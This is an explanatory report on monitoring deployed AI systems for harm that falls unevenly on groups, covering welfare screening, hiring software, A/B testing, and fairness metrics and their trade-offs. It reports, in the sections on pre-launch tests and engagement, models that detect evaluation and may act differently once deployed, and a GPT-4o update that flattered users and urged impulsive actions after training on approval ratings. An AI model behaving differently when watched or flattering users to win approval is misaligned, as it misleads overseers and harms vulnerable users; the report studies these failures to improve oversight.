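# Monitoring deployed AI systems for uneven harm, and deciding when to review them

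## What uneven harm from a deployed AI system is

Uneven harm is harm from a deployed AI system that falls more often or more severely on some groups of people than on others. "Deployed" means that an organisation has put the system to work on real cases, such as scoring welfare applications, ranking job candidates or answering the public. Such a system can do well on average and still fail a minority, because a small group has little effect on an average. Suppose a speech recogniser understands 95 percent of all requests, but one request in twenty comes from speakers with an accent for which it manages only 60 percent. Everyone else gets about 97 percent, and the problem is not visible in the overall figure. Ordinary product metrics, such as usage counts, have this weakness and others. Finding uneven harm requires separate measurement, much of which has to happen after launch.

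### Four kinds of harm

A system can wrongly withhold a benefit or opportunity, which researchers call allocative harm. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials falsely accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, and an algorithm played a leading role, according to *The Limits of Ethical AI* by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

Worse service is a less dramatic kind of harm. The speakers in the invented example above have to repeat themselves, rephrase or give up, but they lose no legal entitlement. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) classes these harms as extra labour and lost benefit, and adds the alienation people feel when a product does not recognise who they are. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) concluded from a review of 172 articles and frameworks that the risk is highest where a system takes in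 faces, skin tone or voices.

An AI system can demean people without making any decision about them. In nine days Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, posted more than 4.4 million images. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41 percent of the posts, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualised imagery of women. Anyone can see what is wrong with one of those pictures, but other demeaning outputs look harmless one at a time. Shelby and colleagues cite Latanya Sweeney's 2013 finding that searches for first names associated with Black people brought up a greater percentage of advertisements containing the word "arrest" than searches for names associated with white people. That pattern is visible only when results for the two groups are compared.

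The last kind is injury to health or safety. Shelby and colleagues quote an example from earlier work, the wrongful denial of kidney transplants to patients of colour. They classify it as allocative harm, since a transplant is a scarce resource, but it is also a physical injury to the patient. The kinds often overlap, and about 80 percent of the articles in their review described more than one type of harm. For monitoring, the labels matter mainly because each kind leaves different evidence. A refused application leaves a record, while a user who gives up on a voice assistant may leave none.

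The severity of harm matters as well as its frequency. If a system wrongly delays payments to two groups at the same rate, the delays will still do more damage to the group with less in savings.

### The people a system affects

The affected population is everyone the system's outputs bear on, whether or not they use it. The women in Grok's pictures, for example, may never have used the chatbot. In *Appendix A* of its framework for managing AI risk, NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes end users, who use a system for some purpose, from affected individuals and communities, who "do not necessarily interact with the deployed system or application".

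In hiring, the people who use an AI system can be a very different group from the people it affects, because recruiters use the software to screen applicants. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026) reports that one applicant accuses Workday, a company that sells such software, of blocking him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him. More than 15,000 people have joined an age discrimination claim in a federal case against the company, *Mobley v. Workday*, according to *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog's summary of the court filings. Workday contests these allegations and calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge".

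That defence depends on the difference between a provider, the organisation that builds or supplies a system (here, Workday), and a deployer, the organisation that uses it (here, each employer). More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, and each one switches on and configures the disputed features itself. So a single employer sees only its own applicants, who may be too few to reveal a pattern, while Workday did not make the final hiring decisions.

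Applicants see the least, because a rejection ordinarily comes with no explanation of what produced it. Yet Bot Mutiny reports that to be part of the age claim, they must show that they were "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened", and Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored them. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes more generally that people may not immediately realise that a pervasive harm has affected them. An organisation that waits for complaints will therefore miss some of the harm, and guessing what affected people think is no substitute for complaints. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that, in research on AI in welfare decisions, people who did not receive benefits systematically overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when the researchers paid them for a realistic guess.

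### The vocabulary of measurement

Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. The model turned 15 facts about an applicant's behaviour and circumstances into a risk score, and applications scoring above 0.56 went to a human investigator. None of the 15 was gender or ethnic background, though some could act as proxies for them. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the investigator could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. A flag did not mean rejection, so the harm to watch for was a wrongful investigation.

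A subgroup is a part of the affected population defined by one feature or a combination, such as older women. Disaggregation means computing a metric separately for each subgroup instead of once for everyone. For Smart Check, the city chose as its metric the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. In the model's first version, that share was 17.68 percent for applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.70 percent for Dutch applicants. The gap is how far apart the two values are, and it can be expressed as a difference (about 4 percentage points) or as a ratio (1.29). These can leave very different impressions, so anyone reporting a gap has to state which one they mean.

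Breaking results down by group reveals disparities only between the groups someone thought to compare. A tool can treat women as a whole and older people as a whole acceptably and still treat older women badly. In a related case, Lighthouse Reports found that when Amsterdam adjusted its model to treat nationalities more equally, the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, and that the city had not tried to correct for anything but nationality.

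Deciding whether a flag was wrong requires an outcome label, which is the right answer as learned later. For a loan, the label is whether the borrower repaid. For Smart Check, it was whether an investigator judged that the application had warranted investigation, and the city admitted that this labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If investigators are harsher on one group, their labels will make a model biased against that group look accurate. For many systems, labels arrive late or never.

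Drift is change over time in the data a system receives, or in how those data relate to outcomes. It can happen without anyone changing the model. If layoffs bring a new sort of applicant to the welfare office, the data have drifted. If the city changes its rules on savings, the same bank balance can lead to a different outcome, so the relation between data and outcome has drifted even though the applicants have not changed.

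### Why tests before launch cannot settle the matter

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST in March as AI 800-4, makes an official case for monitoring AI systems after launch. Staff at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began with 23 papers and held three virtual workshops in April and May 2025. Two were small and by invitation, one for 33 federal experts and one for 26 experts from universities, civil society and industry. The third drew 157 people from a NIST consortium. (The report gives a total of "over 250", but these figures add up to 216.) The reading list grew to 87 papers, with a cutoff in June 2025, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. The report is a careful collection of what practitioners find difficult, mostly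 about generative AI, and does not measure how often pre-launch tests miss something.

Its reasons are still persuasive. Developers mostly test in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. AI outputs also tend to vary even for the same input, so a test covers only a sample of a system's behaviour. This matters most for small groups, because a failure that occurs one time in a hundred could easily be missed in a test set with thirty people from the group. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently once deployed. Organisations also put systems into new or changing contexts, with consequences nobody foresaw.

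People find uses for an AI system that it wasn't tested for. Every system has an intended purpose, the use it was specified and tested for, but a general chatbot's purpose is so broad that no test covers it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that teachers drafting lesson plans and software developers may rely on the same model in vastly different ways. The users may differ too, and one participant in the NIST workshops wanted to know who was actually using a system, "children, elder care, doctors, offices", because the stakes depend on who they are.

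The world in which a system is used also matters. Amsterdam is a useful example because the city tested its system. It ran its first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag applicants without Dutch citizenship, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag those with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city then reweighted the training data, giving some past cases more influence and others less, and most of the nationality gap disappeared. In its public algorithm register, the city reported a favourable bias analysis on almost all sensitive characteristics.

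In the summer of 2023, the model went live in a pilot on all incoming applications. It now wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the original problem. The number of investigations also rose, although the aim had been to reduce it.

Lighthouse Reports could explain part of this. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas the city's caseworkers had flagged only around 7 percent of the beneficiary population, so the model probably flagged too readily. The reversal between groups is harder to explain. The figures also need caution, because the city ran the journalists' analyses on its own data and could not fully replicate some of its earlier results. One short pilot is also weak evidence of how often such reversals happen, and evidence on how gaps change over longer periods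 comes from other systems. But the pilot does show that passing a bias test before deployment doesn't guarantee that a system will be unbiased in use. The test was still worth running, because it caught a serious bias before it harmed any applicant.

### The monitoring loop

Monitoring for uneven harm is a cycle of five steps: collect signals, compute group metrics, compare them with a threshold, trigger a review, act.

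The signals include inputs and outputs, outcome labels where they exist, complaints, and incident reports, but none is sufficient alone. In *Position*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop argue for combining information on where organisations have integrated a model, how people use it, and what incidents and impacts follow, because usage data alone cannot establish that a system caused a harm.

An analyst uses the signals to compute the chosen metric for each subgroup, usually over a fixed window such as a month, and then compares the gap with a limit. Participants in the NIST workshops asked for such limits, "deviation thresholds" measured from an agreed baseline. The choice of limit can determine whether a gap raises an alarm. The 22 percent gap between women and men in Amsterdam is a ratio of 1.22, which would have raised an alarm if the city had set a limit of 1.2 but not if it had set one of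 1.25.

Software can run this part of the cycle unattended. Amazon SageMaker Clarify, a commercial tool, recomputes bias metrics on each scheduled window of live data. It sends an alert when a metric's confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, falls outside an allowed range. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes the tool and shows that it is unusual. The open-source fairness toolkits AIF360 and Fairlearn evaluate a model at a single point in time, and none of the seven monitoring tests in a widely cited 28-test checklist for production systems from 2017 covers fairness. In the NIST workshops, one participant asked "how do we see certain groups aren't disproportionately experiencing an adverse event", and Rao and colleagues listed the question among the gaps in current practice.

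A review trigger is a condition, set in advance, that requires someone to re-examine the system. Without that requirement, an alert is of little use. Setting the condition in advance matters because once a gap has appeared, the people who run a product have strong reasons to find it tolerable. A trigger can be based on a metric, or it can be an event such as a new model version or a new population of users. Workshop participants complained that organisations often have no clear plan for responding to an anomaly and don't make clear who can act on it.

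The review ends in a decision, which may or may not be to repair the system. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) distinguishes corrective action, continued monitoring, collecting more data, and no immediate intervention. It applied statistical tests to established fairness benchmarks and found too little evidence for many gaps that would otherwise have prompted a fix. For those gaps, it recommended continued monitoring or collecting more data instead. An organisation can also withdraw the system, as Amsterdam did when it announced in late November 2023 that it would shelve Smart Check.

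## What product analytics measures and what it misses

An organisation that runs an AI system usually monitors it already. Its dashboard shows whether the system is up, how long it takes to respond (latency), how many people have started using it (adoption), how many come back (retention), what it earns or saves, and how satisfied its users are on average. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems from the Point of View of AI Ethics*, by Kemell, Nurminen and Vakkuri, sorts such measures into seven categories, including infrastructure, business and user metrics. Fairness is one of the model metrics, listed alongside training time and number of parameters. The scheme is a proposal based on earlier literature, so it doesn't show how many organisations have a fairness metric.

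The NIST workshops led to a different division, with six categories of monitoring:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operational: whether the service stays consistent
- human factors: whether outputs are good and the system is transparent to people
- security: whether the system can withstand attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it follows laws and rules
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes human flourishing

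A product dashboard covers the operational category well and parts of the functionality and human factors categories. None of the six categories is specifically about differences between groups, so a team could report on all of them without computing any metric by group.

### How an A/B test decides a launch

Companies run A/B tests to find out whether a change is an improvement. An A/B test randomly assigns users to the old version or the new one. The two groups should therefore be alike in other respects, so a difference in their later behaviour is evidence of the change's effect. Companies usually estimate the average treatment effect, which is the mean of some metric under the new version minus its mean under the old. Many companies also choose an "overall evaluation criterion", a single metric they use to decide whether a change has succeeded.

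*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year. Nobody can deliberate at length over each one, so a written rule is useful.

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) explains Spotify's rule for deciding whether a new version passes an A/B test. In the paper's example, minutes of music played is the success metric and must rise, while minutes of podcasts played is a guardrail and must not fall by more than a set margin. The new version passes this guardrail when the data rule out δ ≤ −m, where δ is the average effect on podcast minutes and m is the margin. The share of users who experience a crash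 must not increase significantly, and a further check confirms that each version received its intended share of users.

This rule can stop a change that makes the service slightly worse for everyone. But δ is typically an average over all users, for both the guardrails and the success metric, so a change that seriously harms a few people can pass every test.

### A better average and a worse result

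Suppose a benefits-screening system handles 10,000 cases a month, 9,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. It flags some cases and sends them to an investigator, and some of those flags are wrong. The developers then release an update.

| | Cases a month | Wrongly flagged before | Wrongly flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 9,000 | 360 (4%) | 270 (3%) |
| Group B | 1,000 | 140 (14%) | 200 (20%) |
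| Everyone | 10,000 | 500 (5.0%) | 470 (4.7%) |

The overall rate of wrongful flags has fallen, but group B's rate has risen by six percentage points, and the gap between the groups has grown from 10 points to 17. Group B makes up a tenth of the cases but now accounts for 43 percent of the wrongful flags, up from 28 percent.

The overall rate is 0.9 times group A's rate plus 0.1 times group B's, so a fall of one percentage point in group A's rate offsets a rise of nine points in group B's. With group A at 3 percent, group B's rate could have reached 23 percent before the overall rate returned to where it started.

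Someone might still defend the update, because it spares 30 people a month from a wrongful investigation. Whether that gain justifies the extra burden on group B is a matter of judgement, but a manager who sees only the overall rate won't know about the burden.

Many dashboards would not show even the overall rate of wrongful flags, because someone has to investigate a flag to establish that it was wrong. They would show cases processed, minutes per case and the share of caseworkers using the tool, and these could all look excellent.

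### People who are missing from the data

The screening system's users are the caseworkers, who log in and answer the satisfaction survey, while applicants are the cases they process. Health care has the same split between the clinicians who use a tool and the patients it affects. *AI Monitoring*, a guide from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, therefore treats user adoption and patient outcomes as separate things to monitor, alongside statistical performance.

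With chatbots, the person whom product analytics misses is often someone the user is talking about, who has no way to rate the chatbot's response. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, using software that summarises conversations without exposing them to researchers. In some, Claude labelled a person in the user's life "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive" and told the user what to do about the relationship.

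People whom a system serves badly may also stop using it, which removes their bad experiences from the figures. Suppose that after the update half of group B's applicants give up applying. The system now wrongly flags 270 of 9,000 people in group A and 100 of 500 in group B, or 3.9 percent overall. The rate has improved again, from 4.7 percent, although the system has not changed since the update and 500 people a month have gone without benefits they may have been entitled to. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) warns of this effect in search and recommendation, where average metrics can improve because members of an under-represented group have left.

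If developers retrain a system on data from its remaining users, the loss of some users can cause more to leave. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) models users who leave in proportion to the errors they suffer. In the earlier speech recogniser example, one round of such departures cuts the badly understood speakers' share of requests from 5 percent to about 3 percent. The next version is trained on fewer of their voices, so it understands them less well and more of them leave. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) derives a similar feedback loop, and gives medical diagnostic tools as another example of a product people may abandon because of its errors.

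Both of these are mathematical models that assume people leave, but real people may not. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026) rechecked the profiles of drivers on an online platform in December 2018 and counted as gone anyone who had received no new reviews. Minority drivers were more likely than others to have stayed, and among newcomers there was no evidence that minority drivers left more often. Retention by group is therefore worth computing, but equal retention is weak evidence of equal treatment, because some people, such as benefits applicants, may have nowhere else to go.

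### Harm that appears after the test

Sigerson and colleagues cite a survey of 13 organisations in which most A/B tests ran for two weeks or less. Their standard problem is to use seven days of clicks, comments and return visits to predict a change's effect on daily users six months later. They note that a similar problem may arise when a company adjusts a chatbot's model or standing instructions.

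Short tests usually lead to the right commercial decision. Netflix researchers reviewed 200 tests and found that the launch decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months in 95 percent of them. The exceptions often involve quality. Facebook once removed some of the ranking terms that held back clickbait and similar material for a random set of users. After a month those users were more active by most measures, so a two-week test would probably have supported the change, but after two years they were less active.

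However, this evidence compares short-term business results with long-term ones, so it doesn't establish how well a short test predicts harm. In the benefits example, the investigation, the missed rent and the appeal could each happen well after a two-week test ends.

Some delayed harm also happens outside the product. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) is about sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. The effect described in the title emerges over time in people's dealings with each other, which a chatbot's logs cannot record.

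### Harm that raises engagement

A harmful change can also improve the metrics that decide a launch. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with a total of 1,604 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot designed to be either sycophantic or not. The sycophantic version left people 25 percent more convinced that they were in the right and 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. A team running an A/B test on ratings and return visits would have picked the sycophantic version, and part of the harm would have fallen on the other person in the conflict. The experiment measured what people said they would do, so the effect on actual behaviour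 may be smaller.

Data from real use support the same conclusion. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. This held even when the user had visibly come to believe something false. Approval was well below the baseline when users had acted on what the chatbot said, which they often regretted. Ratings can therefore help detect harm that users recognise, but they are a poor guide to harm users don't notice.

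OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's decision to launch an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Offline evaluations, which are tests on prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good. In a small A/B test, aggregate metrics such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns suggested that users liked the new model. But some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed sycophancy as a risk, but no pre-launch evaluation measured it. The testers did not explicitly flag it either, as some of them were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

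OpenAI launched the update based on the numbers, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It began the rollout on April 24, 2025 and completed it the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27, and the company began to withdraw the update the next day.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the fault because it measured user approval, which the model had been partly trained to win. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the signals used to train the model, and OpenAI believes this helped weaken the signal that had held sycophancy in check.

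*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that people who tried this version were more likely to return daily, according to four employees. The possible harm is uneven. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that serious problems could arise "for a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental health professionals told the reporters that this may understate the risk, since 5 to 15 percent of the population could be prone to delusional thinking.

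The withdrawal only partly fixed the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was also too sycophantic. Many users found the withdrawn model irritating, and their complaints quickly exposed it, but people who believed the flattery had little reason to complain.

OpenAI has since addressed the mistake directly by committing to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, relying on expert judgement if necessary. It had earlier promised, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That promise is weaker, because a user can remain satisfied with a false belief for a long time.

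### Two kinds of monitoring, and who pays for them

Product analytics and monitoring for uneven harm may draw on the same logs, but they count different things.

| | Product analytics | Monitoring for uneven harm |
|---|---|---|
| Unit counted | A user, session or request | A person the output affects, whether or not they use the system |
| Denominator | All active users, or all users in the test | Everyone in a subgroup who was exposed to the harm, including people who have since left |
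| Time horizon | Days or weeks for a test, a quarter or a year for business results | As long as the harm takes to appear, which may be months or years |
| Owner | The product team | Product staff together with someone who answers for the affected population |
| What counts as success | The average improves and no guardrail fails | No subgroup's rate of harm, and no gap, exceeds a limit set in advance |

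It matters who owns a deployed model, because someone has to want to know whether it causes uneven harm. IHI reports that some health organisations assign each model jointly to a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. The clinical lead's role is to understand the context of care, which the other two may know only through data.

Participants in the NIST workshops doubted that most organisations have a reason to do this kind of monitoring. One complained that makers and deployers of AI lack requirements or incentives "to worry about harms to human stakeholders". Another said that monitoring needs "customer buy-in", because customers otherwise have no incentive to pay for it. In hiring software, for example, the customer is the employer, and the applicants who would benefit pay nothing. Participants also mentioned a habit of moving fast and breaking things, even in high-consequence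 fields, and the lack of any incentive to report incidents. Competition adds to the pressure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an October 2025 memo to OpenAI's staff set a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

Good incentives would still leave two obstacles that workshop participants named, Goodhart's law and the streetlight effect. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target, which fairly describes thumbs-up ratings in the GPT-4o case. The streetlight effect is the habit of searching where data are plentiful, which favors session logs over the scarcer records of what happened to rejected applicants.

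The participant who asked how to tell whether some groups suffer more adverse events than others wondered whether different types of incident reporting might help, but proposed no method. Rao and colleagues placed the question under large-scale impacts and cited a difficulty from the literature, which is that a harm spread over thousands of people may be unobservable in any one of them. In the benefits example, each of group B's 200 wrongful flags looks like an ordinary mistake, so a caseworker who reviewed them one by one might never suspect a pattern.

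### What experiments can offer if analysts split them by group

A product team could reasonably argue that it already has most of the tools it needs to monitor for uneven harm, and only has to break its results down by group. It has detailed logs, and its experiments can show that a particular change caused a particular gap between groups, which is hard to establish by observing a live system.

In *Fairness through Experimentation*, Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020) analysed a year of LinkedIn's experiments using a measure of inequality between users. Changes that had no effect on average often helped some users and hurt others. One feature promotion did no harm on average but made engagement more unequal, and LinkedIn eventually cancelled it. Each month, a core team selected the experiments with the largest effects on inequality and met the people who had run them, who often had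 not intended those effects.

In the benefits example, the overall average hides an effect that is detectable within group B. Suppose the office divides one month's cases evenly between the old version and the new. The overall rates differ by 0.3 percentage points, less than the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) of about 0.4, so an analyst would report no detectable change. Within group B, a much smaller sample, the rates differ by 6 points. That is about two and a half times the standard error for that group, and would be significant by the usual test.

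Splitting every experiment by group makes false alarms more likely. *Representation-Aware Experimentation* (2022), also from LinkedIn, points out that a company running hundreds of tests a day has to allow for multiple testing and for differences too small to matter in practice. If 200 tests a day each compared five groups at the usual 5 percent significance level, about 50 comparisons would appear significant by chance. Health systems have a more basic problem because, according to IHI, no off-the-shelf tools yet exist to track a model continuously by patient subgroup.

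Even a flawless experiment cannot show how many people a change has harmed, because nobody experiences the same moment under both versions. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) proves that the data generally give only a lower and an upper limit on that number. For the benefits update, the lower limit is 60 people a month, the net rise in wrong flags in group B. The upper limit is 470, which assumes that the old version would have cleared everyone the new version wrongly flags. Without the split by group, the lower limit would be zero. The operator of a scoring system can narrow the range by running both versions on the same applications and seeing which flags change. This is not possible with a chatbot, because what people say next depends on its last reply.

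The larger problem is the use of engagement as the metric. LinkedIn's analysis measured its own members' engagement, such as sessions and job applications, so it could not detect harm to anyone else. High engagement can also be mistaken for benefit. In a study by OpenAI and MIT that Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe, the people with the worst mental and social outcomes were, on average, those who used ChatGPT the most. The study does not establish whether heavy use caused their problems, but a dashboard that broke engagement down by group could have made the people who were doing worst look like the product's most loyal users.

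## Metrics that show who bears the harm

An analyst who splits results by group still has to choose what to measure. For the benefits-screening system, that could be how many applicants it flags, how many it flags wrongly, how many genuine cases it misses, or how much damage each mistake does. Which group appears worse off often depends on the measure, and under common conditions no system can make all of these measures equal across groups.

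### Rates for yes-or-no decisions

Once the outcome labels are in, each person falls into one of four boxes. A true positive (TP) is someone the system rightly flagged, and a false positive (FP) is someone it wrongly flagged. A false negative (FN) is a genuine case that it missed, and a true negative (TN) is someone it rightly left alone. The usual metrics are ratios of these counts, computed separately for each group:

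| Metric | Formula |
|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone in the group |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) |
| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) |
| Precision, or positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) |

Selection rates are the easiest metrics to obtain because they need no outcome labels. They reveal exclusion, for example when software rarely puts older applicants forward for interview. The four-fifths rule in US employment law is based on comparing them. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers equal selection rates well suited to hiring and university admissions, where the law may call for them, but hard to justify when predicting crime.

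Selection rates don't measure whether the decisions were right. An employer could choose men on merit and women at random and still report equal rates. The way data is prepared can also make figures equal. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites work by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data so that every group had the same base rate, or share of people with the outcome in question. Traditional measures then showed parity, but data from audit studies, which typically send employers matched applications from different groups, still showed a disparity of about 10 percent.

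The two error rates do depend on whether the system's decisions are correct. The false positive rate is the chance that someone who should not be flagged is flagged, and the false negative rate is the chance that someone who should be flagged is missed. Amsterdam's metric for Smart Check resembled the false positive rate but divided wrongful flags by all applicants, not just those who should not have been flagged. Suppose the false positive rate is 10 percent in both of two groups, but half of group A and only a tenth of group B warrant investigation. The system then wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone in A and 9 percent of everyone in B. An applicant who does not warrant investigation faces the same risk in either group, but group B as a whole faces more wrongful investigations relative to its size. Calculating either error rate also requires labels for people the system did not flag. Many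 organisations never collect these, though appeal and overturn rates can fill part of the gap.

Many systems produce a risk score, and for those there is calibration: a score of 20 percent should mean 20 percent in every group. With S for the score, Y = 1 for the outcome and G for the group, the condition is

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s, for every score s and every group g.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) points out that without calibration, a decision-maker has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently according to their group. Checking calibration exposes scores that understate one group's risk. A patient with a true risk of 30 percent but a score of 20 percent, for example, may go untreated. But a crude score can also be calibrated. If a lender gives everyone in a district the district's average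 default rate, the score is calibrated for that district, yet the most reliable borrowers there pay more because of their neighbours' defaults.

### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Suppose a screening system scores every applicant at either 80 or 20 percent and flags those at 80. There are two groups of 1,000 people, and the score is perfectly calibrated in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
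|---|---|---|
| People scored 80% (genuine cases among them) | 500 (400) | 200 (160) |
| People scored 20% (genuine cases among them) | 500 (100) | 800 (160) |
| Base rate | 50% | 32% |
| False positive rate | 100 / 500 = 20% | 40 / 680 = 6% |
| False negative rate | 100 / 500 = 20% | 160 / 320 = 50% |

People in group A who should not have been flagged are more than three times as likely to be flagged as such people in group B. The system misses half of the genuine cases in group B, compared with a fifth in group A. Group A bears more of the harm if a flag leads to an intrusive investigation, but group B does if it leads to extra support, because more of its members miss out on help they need. Chouldechova notes that courts use risk scores in both ways, some to set penalties and others to direct services that reduce reoffending.

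Redesigning the score cannot remove the conflict. Chouldechova derives an identity that ties the error rates to precision (PPV) and the base rate p:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. Likewise, if both error rates are the same, precision has to differ. Suppose a new system has false positive and false negative rates of 20 percent in both groups. In A, 80 percent of its flags are right, as before. In B, it flags 256 of the 320 genuine cases and 136 of the other 680 people, so only 65 percent of its flags are right. Group B has fewer genuine cases and more people to flag by mistake, so a flag is weaker evidence there.

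Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar result for risk scores in general. They consider scores that are calibrated in each group, that give genuine cases the same average score in both groups, and that give non-cases the same average score in both groups. A score can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The theorem also applies to scores that people assign by judgement.

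Both papers discuss COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for either group. In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended within two years. Because these base rates differ, equal precision made some imbalance in the error rates unavoidable, so both findings can be true. The arithmetic doesn't settle which criterion should have taken priority. It also doesn't show that the base rates are accurate, since they come from recorded offending, which depends partly on policing.

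The conflict can be mild in practice. With 80 percent precision and a 20 percent false negative rate in both groups, base rates of 50 and 45 percent imply false positive rates of 20 and about 16 percent, a gap many organisations would tolerate. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites a study of 18 real datasets in which many models nearly met supposedly incompatible criteria when small gaps were allowed. This is consistent with the theorem, which becomes restrictive as the permitted gaps shrink towards zero. When base rates are far apart, though, someone has to choose which criteria to prioritise.

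The choice of metric should depend on how the decision affects people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives three examples. For a screening test that only triggers a second look, equal false negative rates may matter most. For detention, a false positive means locking up someone who would not have offended, so equal false positive rates matter. A doctor who applies one cut-off to every patient needs a calibrated score. An organisation can often equalise error rates by using a different cut-off for each group, but people with the same score then receive different treatment. It should report the other metrics alongside the one it equalises, so that people can see what the choice made worse. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) observes that practitioners rarely consider more than one metric.

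A longer list of metrics wouldn't certify that a system is fair. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that if the data for two groups differ at all, a system can pass every test on a finite checklist and still fail a test that isn't on it. The proof counts any statistical difference between the groups as a possible failure, including differences that harm nobody, so a team that starts from a specific harm and picks metrics to match can skip most of the other tests.

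### The worst-off group and the worst harms

A gap between groups can close for a bad reason. After the update in the earlier benefits example, the system wrongly flagged 3 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B. Raising A's rate to 20 percent would eliminate the gap and help no one. Worst-group performance avoids this problem. For a harm, it is simply the highest rate in any group:

worst-group harm = max over g of (people harmed in group g / people in group g)

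This number improves only when the worst-treated group is treated better. It doesn't measure how the other groups are treated, and it is sensitive to chance. If 20 groups of 50 people all have a true error rate of 10 percent, the highest observed rate will typically be about 18 percent by chance alone.

None of these rates distinguishes a late payment from an eviction. To do that, an analyst gives each harm a weight w for its severity and computes the average weighted harm per person:

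H(g) = (sum of w over all harms in group g) / (people in group g)

Suppose among every 1,000 people, group A has 50 late payments and one eviction, while group B has 30 late payments and four evictions. Group A has more incidents, 51 to 34. But if an eviction counts as much as 100 late payments, group B is much worse off, with harm equal to 430 late payments against group A's 150. Group B is worse off whenever an eviction counts as more than about seven late payments, so people who all weight it above that can agree on the ranking without agreeing on an exact weight.

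Weights are often this uncertain. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to identify someone who will reoffend is anywhere from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as wrongly rating someone high risk. *AI Harmonics* (2025) avoids numerical weights by using only the order of the severity levels. This prevents false precision, but an ordering alone cannot show whether three extra evictions outweigh 20 fewer late payments. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) combines severity with frequency to find the categories of AI harm that deserve attention first. It found some of the strongest concentration in physical harm and in damage to property and infrastructure. Its method ranks types of harm, so it would have to be adapted to compare groups of people.

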